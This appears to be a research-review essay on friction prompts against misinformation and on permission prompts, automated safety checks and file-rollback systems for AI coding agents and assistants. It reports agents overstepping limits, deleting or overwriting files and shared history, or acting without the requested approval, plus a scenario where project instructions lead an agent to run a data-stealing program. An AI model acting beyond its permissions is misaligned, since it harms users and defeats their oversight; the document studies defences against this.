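Twitter added an extra tap and an invitation to comment before retweets, so it was hard to tell which one reduced sharing. Guriev and colleagues tested an extra click and a message separately during the 2022 US midterm campaign. The click alone had a small effect. A two-sentence warning about false news reduced sharing of false tweets by 41% and increased sharing of true ones by 25%.

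### Four tweets and five groups

The researchers recruited 3,501 American voters with active Twitter accounts through a company that pays people to answer surveys. Each participant saw four political tweets in random order. Two were true: the Biden administration had opened applications for student debt relief, and Florida schools had to provide bathrooms separated by biological sex. The other two were false, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. One said that Biden was hiring more tax agents than the country has detectives, and the other said that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms.

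Participants could then share one of the four tweets on their own account, or none. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups:

- *No intervention.* People went straight to the sharing screen.
- *Extra click.* The sharing screen told people that they would have to confirm their choice on another screen.
- *Message.* Before the sharing screen, people read "Please think carefully before you retweet" and a reminder that a lot of false news circulates on social media.
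- *Fact-check.* Before the sharing screen, people could open PolitiFact's verdicts on the two false tweets. About 73% opened at least one.
- *Assessment.* People rated how likely each tweet was to be true, and which party it favoured, before deciding whether to share. The other groups answered these questions afterwards.

The assessment group had 353 people, and each of the others had almost 800.

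| Group | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False shares stopped | True shares stopped | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 28.0% | 29.7% | – | – | – |
| Extra click | 24.2% | 29.6% | 14% | 0% | 13 points |
| Message | 16.5% | 37.3% | 41% | −25% | 67 points |
| Fact-check | 14.5% | 21.7% | 48% | 27% | 21 points |
| Assessment | 14.2% | 27.2% | 49% | 9% | 41 points |

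The last three columns compare each group with the first, using unrounded rates. The message, the fact-check and the assessment reduced false sharing by similar amounts, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The message scored highest because more people shared true tweets after reading it.

With groups of this size, chance could easily have produced the extra click's score of 13 points, and perhaps the fact-check's score of 21. Guriev and colleagues call the click's effect on true tweets a precisely estimated zero, but the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The click may have deterred people from sharing true tweets as much as false ones.

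The experiment also measured only part of a confirmation click's effect. The researchers counted a tweet as shared once a participant chose it on the first screen, before the confirmation appeared. Participants who then gave up at the confirmation still counted as sharing the tweet, so the 14% is the effect of *expecting* another click.

Many people dropped out later. In the group with no intervention, 57.7% chose a tweet, but only 13.9% went on to press a copy of Twitter's retweet button, and 11.3% completed the retweet. The researchers had added these steps to keep the false tweets from spreading. Some people probably found the steps tedious, while others may have intended only to answer a survey question.

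The message did not interrupt a choice anyone had already made. In comments on *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Lemoli suggests that it may have led some people to switch from a false tweet to a true one. Switching was easy in the experiment because all four tweets were on the same screen. On a real platform, a prompt usually appears after someone has picked a post, with no true alternative beside it. If the message had stopped the same share of false tweets without adding any true ones, its discrimination would have been 41 points.

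The fact-check would probably do better in practice, because a platform could offer it only to people about to share a false tweet. In the experiment, everyone in that group saw the offer, including people who wanted to share a true one.

### A model of why people share

People could tell the true tweets from the false ones better than their sharing suggests. In the group with no intervention, they gave the true tweets an average 78% chance of being true and the false ones 39%, yet they shared the two kinds about equally often. The false tweets differed widely, with an average of 59% for the one about tax agents and 19% for the one about condoms. A reminder that contains no facts about any particular tweet could therefore help if it led people to use what they already believed.

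In Guriev and colleagues' model, people share political news to seem well informed, to persuade their followers, and to show which side they are on. False news hurts a sharer's reputation if followers recognise it, and is also less persuasive. But it can be a better way to show loyalty, because a person who risks their reputation for a partisan story must be committed to the cause.

In the model, the value to a person of sharing a particular tweet is

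*V* = *a* + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*s* + *b*₃*ts*

Here *t* is how likely the person thinks the tweet is to be true, from 0 to 1, *s* is how well its slant matches their politics, from −2 to 2, and *a* is its general appeal. A stronger concern for reputation raises *b*₁, while *b*₂ and *b*₃ depend on the two political motives. The researchers estimated *b*₃ to be positive, which in the model means people cared more about persuading others than showing loyalty.

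People first decide whether to share anything, and then which tweet. If someone does share, the chance that they choose tweet *j* is

*e*^*V*ⱼ / (sum of *e*^*V* over all four tweets)

The chance that they share anything at all is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*C* − *λI*))

where *C* is the cost of sharing, *I* is the natural logarithm of the sum in the first formula, and *λ* is how much the appeal of the available tweets affects the decision.

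An intervention can change these formulas through three channels. *Updating* of beliefs changes *t* or *s*, greater *salience* of reputation changes the *b*s, and added *cost*, the model's version of friction, raises *C*.

With no intervention, the estimate of salience, *b*₁, was 1.04. A person choosing between two equally appealing, politically neutral tweets, one they were sure was true and one they were sure was false, would therefore be *e*^1.04, or 2.8, times as likely to choose the true one. The ratio was 5.6 with the extra click and 8.5 with the message.

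### How much each channel contributed

To estimate how much each channel contributed, the researchers simulated sharing with different combinations of channels switched on. They then used Shapley decomposition, which averages the effect of adding each channel over every order in which the channels could be switched on. The table gives the resulting changes in sharing, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Tweets | Updating | Salience | Cost | Total |
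| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra click | False | 0.0 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −3.8 |
| Extra click | True | −0.4 | +4.1 | −3.7 | −0.1 |
| Message | False | −1.2 | −7.6 | −2.7 | −11.5 |
| Message | True | +0.7 | +11.3 | −4.4 | +7.6 |
| Fact-check | False | −1.2 | −1.8 | −10.5 | −13.4 |
| Fact-check | True | +0.6 | +6.0 | −14.6 | −8.1 |
| Assessment | False | −0.7 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −13.8 |
| Assessment | True | +0.1 | +7.9 | −10.6 | −2.5 |

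Cost accounts for about three quarters of the extra click's effect on false tweets, while salience accounts for about two thirds of the message's effect. The click and the message added almost the same cost, so by these estimates the message did better because of its content. The click also increased salience a little, which cancelled out its cost for true tweets. But the click's estimated cost was too small to distinguish from zero, so its row in the table is the least certain.

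Changes in belief contributed little to the effect of any of the interventions. Belief in the false tweets fell by only about six percentage points among people who could open the fact-checks, and by five among those who read the message.

Guriev and colleagues conclude that fact-checking works through salience rather than updating, and suggest that platforms could replace expensive fact-checks with a quick automated flag and a reminder. Their figures support this only weakly, because the added effort for users accounts for 78% of the fact-check's effect on false tweets, and salience contributed only slightly more than updating. An automated flag might well require less effort from users, but the experiment did not test one.

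### What the estimates rest on

The researchers inferred, rather than measured, concern for reputation from how strongly people's choices followed their beliefs about what was true. Someone who had been distracted, or who did not want to mislead their friends, would respond to the message in the same way. The researchers also inferred cost, which includes any general fall in sharing that the appeal of the tweets cannot explain. Boredom with the survey therefore counts as cost, as does a feeling that the researchers disapproved of sharing.

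The model also requires data on what people believed when they decided to share, but most participants reported their beliefs afterwards. They might have rated a tweet as more likely to be true to justify having shared it. The researchers checked for this by comparing their ratings with those of the assessment group, who rated the tweets first, and found no sign of it in the ratings of truth.

The estimates also depend on assumptions that are harder to check, namely that people's unobserved tastes follow a standard statistical form and that the interventions don't change how much those tastes vary. The model also makes some surprising predictions. About 4% of participants rated all four tweets correctly and with certainty. If training raised that share to 6%, the model predicts that sharing of true tweets would rise by 13 percentage points, which seems far too much for such a small change.

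The sample and the choice of tweets also limit the results. Lemoli notes that the participants were not representative of Twitter users, and asks which true tweets the message led people to share. If it was mainly the one about student debt, which people already considered 88% likely to be true, the message might have less effect when true tweets are harder to recognise.

A later experiment supports this concern. *Fighting misinformation with truth* reports that, among 10,000 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, a nudge to think before sharing could again do better than fact-checks. But users often struggled to tell true news from false, and the interventions worked much better when the choices included uncontroversial true news. The 2022 study is still best known from its November 2023 working paper, which Marquis (2024), one of the four researchers, listed as under revision for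 *Econometrica*.

### Accuracy reminders on Facebook and Twitter

The message in the experiment resembles an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether something is true. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who developed much of this research, argue that most people would rather share accurate news but that social media distracts them. Their 2022 review, *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, covered twenty studies. Guriev and colleagues summarise it as finding that the prompts reduced sharing of false news in every study and that sharing of true news rose in about half, though often by an uncertain amount.

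Nearly all of that evidence came from surveys that asked people what they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on real platforms. In the first, Meta replaced a few of the ads that Facebook users saw over three weeks with accuracy prompts, such as tips for thinking critically or a nine-second video. The experiment included 33 million users.

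Among users who had posted misinformation in the previous week, the share who posted it in the hour after the first prompt fell by 2.6%, from roughly 219 in 10,000 to 213. These users' misinformation posts fell by about 3%, and their other posts fell by less than 1%, a drop small enough to be chance. The prompts' discrimination was therefore about 2 points, compared with 67 for the message in the survey.

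An advertisement is much easier to ignore than a screen that people have to get past, and it does not appear when they are about to share something. The misinformation that people see on Facebook may also be more believable than a ban on condoms, and Lin and Pennycook note that accuracy prompts reduce sharing only when people already doubt the content. Survey participants also knew that researchers were watching. Any of these could explain the difference, so 2 points is not a good estimate of what a prompt at the moment of sharing would achieve, but 67 is probably too high.

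Over the full three weeks, users saw only about three of the Facebook prompts, which had no detectable effect. The second experiment involved about 76,000 Twitter users, and people saw an average of almost three prompts a day for at least eight days. The researchers rotated 50 videos so that people would not start to ignore them. Active users who had previously shared misinformation became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share links to low-quality sites.

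It is unclear whether a single message would keep working without such variety. Participants in the 2022 experiment saw the message once, and Guriev and colleagues acknowledge that its effect might fade with repetition. They also say that repeated reminders could instead turn checking into a habit.

### A simulation of friction and learning

Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, used a computer simulation to explore whether a prompt could teach people to share better posts. The simulated users either wrote new posts or reshared posts from their feeds, normally favouring the most engaging ones. Each post had a quality score unrelated to how engaging it was. A friction prompt stopped some attempts to share, regardless of the post's quality.

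Friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. This was almost inevitable, because the simulated prompt stopped good and bad posts equally often. When users could also learn from the prompt, they sometimes chose later posts by quality instead of engagement. Average quality then rose by more than a third if the prompt stopped one attempt in ten and users always applied what they had learned. Stopping more attempts did not raise quality further, because it also blocked good posts from users who had learned.

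Based on these results, Jahn and colleagues propose a short multiple-choice quiz about a platform's rules before people can share or like a post. They did not simulate the quiz, and they leave testing it to a future field experiment. If people had to pass before they could share, the quiz would be stricter than an ordinary confirmation prompt, because those who failed could not go ahead. The simulation also assumes that answering questions makes people better at recognising quality, which a real quiz would have to achieve. Simulated users can keep applying the lesson after a single prompt, whereas about three reminders on Facebook made no measurable difference over three weeks.

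## Permission prompts in a coding assistant

People in Twitter's reply experiment saw at most two prompts a day, but a programmer using an AI coding agent may have to judge dozens or hundreds. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace the prompts in Claude Code's default setting. With the announcement, it published a study in which 86% of people approved a prompt showing a clearly dangerous command.

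### What Claude Code asks

In Manual mode, the original default, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's guide *Choose a permission mode*. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as start a program or delete a folder. Claude Code can read files in the project folder without asking. Users can allow an action once, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar actions.

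The prompts multiply because a single task can take hundreds of steps. The "Don't ask again" option is of limited help because agents seldom write the same command twice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, surrounded even a simple edit with checks and error messages, and that one of its commands was 330 characters long. A rule allowing only that exact command would probably never apply again, while a rule allowing every command that starts the same way would let the agent edit many other files without asking.

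Many users choose the broad rule. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. These two permissions are much the same in practice, since a Python program can also delete files. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

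### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. That rate could reflect careful review if nearly all the requests were harmless, and most of them probably are. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is a rough guide to harm at best, because a reversible action can still be bad, and most irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer, are presumably fine.

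The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that users' own rules had already allowed. If those rules cover routine commands, the remaining prompts should be for more unusual ones, which makes the high rate more worrying. But the least patient users have probably turned the prompts off, so their approvals are no longer counted. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

In March, Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93%. If it measured both rates the same way, the refusal rate more than halved in five months. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

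Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes out its proposed changes before editing anything. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent carry it out, approve it but review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change.

People are therefore willing to say no to the agent. But "No, keep planning" is also how they ask for a revision, so a programmer who likes most of a plan may well choose it, and the 39% does not show how many bad plans people catch. Plans are still better to ask people about than commands, because they arrive less often, use ordinary language, and deal with what the programmer wants, which the programmer knows better than anyone.

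People can also accept most of an agent's judgement while feeling they are in charge. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI coding agent that argued for one of two defensible options at each of four decisions. A coin flip determined which option it favoured. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible, but the result suggests that a person who sends back a plan for changes may still be adopting most of the agent's views.

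Users who turn off the prompts may still oversee the agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. However, people who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen, and many interruptions had nothing to do with safety. In 17% of them, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

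### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

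The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

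Using both together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 13.6% overall. Commands that got past the check were apparently hard for people to catch too, though six cases are too few to be sure.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their discrimination is unknown. It was at most 13.6 percentage points, the figure if they refused no harmless commands. The check would have had to block about 75% of harmless commands to do as badly, so the missing figure matters less than it would if the two results were closer.

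Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The decline resembles the one in the three-week experiment with phone permissions. But the people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster. Testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from other software. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

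That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that 13.6% applies to real work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings also took risks because they felt safe. It is unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic's announcement describes them as "professional testers" in one place and as "paid developers" in a chart caption, quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support a change to its product.

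The design may also have made the automated check look more effective than it is. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not arise from the agent's work on the task. A check that compares each command with the user's request should catch such a command more easily than one that looks like a reasonable next step.

Even if programmers working on their own projects were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would stop only 41% of dangerous commands. The study is good evidence that approving each command in turn is a weak safeguard, though its estimate of how weak is less reliable.

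### Mistakes by the automated check

In Anthropic's "auto mode", a separate language model reviews proposed actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action look justified. A quick filter passes most actions, and the model reasons at greater length only about those the filter flags.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 actions that Claude Code had taken for the company's employees. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, while the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. A false alarm is also less disruptive than an unnecessary prompt, since the agent usually finds another way to proceed and the user doesn't have to do anything. Subtracting the 0.4% from the 89% in the later study gives a discrimination of almost 89 percentage points. This figure is approximate because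 it combines different versions of the check and different sets of commands.

The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had never mentioned.

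Some of the 52 cases were found because an employee had refused the action. People who know their project can therefore catch important mistakes, some of which the check would presumably have missed. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Its August study suggests that few people review so carefully.

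*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of the check, tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed considerably more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not examine some file edits.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety system had flagged them for review. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

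These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose serious harm occurred in 24 of 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the system flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rates for all sessions, which would show whether one mode was safer.

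Users could also choose their mode at the time, and Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. People working on live databases may therefore have kept the prompts on, and their mistakes would have been more serious in either mode. Even with the prompts on, some commands ran without one, because about half of users had rules that allowed them. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the study with testers.

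### Habit, deadlines and what can be undone

Programmers' accounts help explain why they approve so many requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a later survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those who answered, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

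One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third, with three hours left to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Testing afterwards could be a sensible way to find a bug in the code, but it would not restore a deleted folder.

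In the survey, 77% of participants said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost everyone was more willing to let an agent read files than change them. For deleting files, 69% were less willing, and 23% said they would never allow it. Several interviewees considered whether they could undo any damage. One relied on backups and on Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of a project's files, and preferred to delete files personally when necessary.

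However, the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online forums may care more about permissions than most people. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts state whether and how an action can be reversed, and that irreversible actions get a stronger warning or an extra confirmation. This would tell users something they often don't know and let designers drop many prompts about actions that are easy to undo. The paper also warns against software that learns from repeated approvals what to allow in future, since users may have given those approvals because they were tired or facing a deadline.

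### Commands without their effects

Even an attentive programmer may be unable to tell what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files or could have done so. The reports covered 13 products, and 97 were about Claude Code. The researchers judged that the approval process had contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. Some involved both.

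A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the file contains, and the command runs whatever is in it. The prompt looks routine because many projects use a file with that name to install themselves. A long command can be just as hard to understand. Codex asked one user to approve several lines of code just to replace one word in a file.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but doubts that an automated check will either. A project's instructions might tell the agent to download files with a particular program before running its tests, and that program might steal the user's data. The command would look like an ordinary part of the job to both a person and the check. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

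The 290 reports can't show how much the prompts help, because a user who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it. They also don't show that turning off the prompts is especially dangerous. The prompts were off in 80 of the reports (28%), and a quarter of Claude Code sessions also start with them off, although the two figures cover different products and periods. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent, and another 29% took considerable work to repair.

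### Undoing changes instead of approving them

Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that asks for approval after the work instead of before each command. ("YOLO mode" is a common name for running an agent without prompts.) The agent's changes go into a separate storage area, so the user's real files stay as they were. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier version. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to keep them.

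The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also deleted or overwrote files it should not have touched. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, the real files were safe in all 11 tasks until the final review. In eight tasks, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In one of these, a tool meant to check code for errors had deleted two files, and the agent judged this unusual and undid the deletion.

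In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as a normal part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent assumed the script was supposed to do that. Only the user could have prevented the loss, by noticing the deletion in the final list. A program answered the prompts in these tests, so the tests don't show how often a person would notice. Reviewing the actual changes once should be easier than judging hundreds of commands in advance, but users could start approving those changes out of habit too.

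YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 decisions from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and succeeded about as often. It still prompts the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places, because nothing can undo the leak of a password. It protects only files on the user's own computer, so it cannot recall a sent email or restore a database on someone else's server.

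### The new default

*PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. According to Anthropic's guide, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when people use it in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law start in Manual mode instead.

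In auto mode, the agent can edit most files in the project folder without a check, because programmers can usually review and reverse those edits. The check covers most other actions that could change something. By default, it blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, changing a live service, or sending sensitive data elsewhere. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return until the user approves an action.

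Users can override many of the blocks, but a general "yes" in the conversation is not enough. For example, to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, they have to name the branch (line of work) it may overwrite. As with the experimental dialog that made people type a software publisher's name, users have to think about the detail that makes the action dangerous. They can also approve a blocked action from a list, which takes less thought.

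The actions that now reach the user for approval should be dangerous more often than before. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check performs as it did in March, missing 17% of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. About one blocked action in six would then be dangerous, so a user asked only about blocked actions would have far more reason to read each request than one asked about every action. Anthropic's August figures do not cover how people respond to these rarer requests.

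Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers caught few dangerous commands, but a programmer who turns the prompts on for one risky change sees fewer of them than someone who leaves them on all day, and has more to lose than a paid tester.

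## Permission prompts for people who do not write software

Most people who use AI assistants never see a shell command. Their assistants send emails, book rides and look through files, and to judge a permission request, they may only need to remember whether they asked for the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people outside the software industry do this. When they had to approve every action, they refused about 60% of the actions they had not requested, whereas Claude Code's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. People who wrote their own rules in advance stopped only 40% of such unrequested actions.

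### What assistants asked in mid-2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. If an agent had permission settings, they gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder of files, tried each setting, and then withdrew the access. The products tended either to ask for permission constantly or to leave the decision to a language model that users had little control over.

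ChatGPT's chat mode requested permission before every action that required it, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and used Gmail without requesting permission.

The Claude chatbot let users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each kind of action. With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without a prompt, apparently because it had inferred permission from the user's request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but people who choose that setting would expect a prompt. They could prevent the behaviour only by disabling the tool.

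Once users had given Claude Cowork permission to read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke it within the app, and an old session still had the permission when they reopened it. Anthropic has since changed how most Claude apps handle approvals, so some of these details may be out of date. Researchers have often neglected revocation too. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

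### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan recruited American adults online in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed the responses of 113 people. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The assistant proposed 11 necessary actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven that went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, data or recipient.

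The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real accounts. Yan had no institutional sponsor or access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Participants did give informed consent, and the study did not record their names.

The experiment compared three designs:

- *Approve everything.* 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- *Model review.* A language model that knew the task had decided beforehand which actions could run automatically. It let eight run and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. 44 people used this design.
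- *Standing rules.* 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
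| Approve everything | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The third group blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved everything, with a margin of error of 12 points. The gap between standing rules and model review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

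People rarely blocked necessary actions. With the first design, they allowed 94.1% of these, and their discrimination was about 54 percentage points. With model review, 96.9% went ahead and discrimination was about 51 points. Yan reports that completion was also high with standing rules. "Never" rules alone blocked 11 of that group's 385 necessary actions, so its discrimination was at most 37 points.

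The model had flagged every unrequested action, and people approved nearly half of them. Refusing all ten flagged actions without asking anyone would have stopped all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 necessary ones, for a discrimination of 73 points. But one of those three was the ride to the airport, and missing a flight is worse than paying for an unwanted lounge pass. People helped mainly by approving necessary actions that the model had flagged.

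Standing rules saved little time on the first day because people spent about 31 seconds choosing them. They spent about another 98 seconds on the prompts, compared with 142 for people who approved everything. On a second day with the same rules, they might save around 45 seconds.

### Calling the airport and posting in public

People treated the seven unrequested actions very differently. The table shows the share of prompts for each action that people approved.

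| Unrequested action | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
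| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Approving the call to the airport may not have been a mistake, since the call was free and might have been useful. Without that call, people who approved everything would have blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the person would have welcomed it. For example, someone about to travel may well want $12 insurance. The discrimination scores therefore measure how well people kept the assistant to its task, which is only loosely related to how well they prevented harm. The timesheet is a better test of harm, because the assistant proposed to delete it permanently for no reason connected with the trip. About a third of the people who approved everything let the assistant delete it.

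### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Most people who wrote standing rules decided very little in advance. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and nearly half the group chose "ask" for all four categories. This may explain why standing rules did poorly, which is surprising because people who decide in advance can think calmly about what they want.

These rules triggered prompts for 199 of the 245 unrequested actions, and people approved 133 of those (66.8%). Another 15 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31. Most of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because someone had just approved them.

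The broad categories gave people one reason to choose "ask". A person who forbids all spending will not get a ride to the airport, and a person who allows all spending may end up with an unwanted lounge pass. This is probably not the whole explanation, because people also hesitated to commit to a rule when their preferences were clear. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about two example actions in each category. In 22 cases, people in the standing-rules group gave the same firm answer for both actions, either "never" twice or "allow" twice, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

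It is harder to explain why people in this group then approved so many of the prompts. Those who had chosen "never" did not see prompts in that category, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. This can account for only part of the difference, because even if people would have refused all 46 actions that never reached a prompt, they would have approved 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who approved everything.

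Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the standing-rules group saw far fewer prompts than the people who approved everything, and about as many as the model-review group, who approved only 46% of the unrequested actions. The groups also didn't seem to differ much in what they had wanted beforehand. When Yan adjusted for people's answers to the earlier questions, the gap in approval between standing rules and model review shrank only from 20.6 points to 19.5.

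Assignment was only partly random, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Yan first assigned people to all three designs at random, then recruited more people for standing rules alone to fill that group. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the standing-rules group blocked 25 points less than the approve-everything group, so the later recruits did not create the difference.

However, only 16 of those 94 people had used standing rules. If people were equally likely to get each design, about 31 should have used them, and chance would rarely produce such a large shortfall. More people may have dropped out of that group, perhaps because its design had an extra step, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to go along with the assistant.

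The data don't show what people thought a prompt meant. Someone who has written a rule saying "ask" may take the prompt as proof that the assistant is behaving properly, and so look less closely at the proposed action. Or they may have chosen "ask" because they expected to say yes. Some clearly did not expect to, because they had said "never" to a similar example. In 56 cases, such people had chosen "ask" as their rule and then saw a prompt for the action. They approved it 24 times. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may not have been paying attention.

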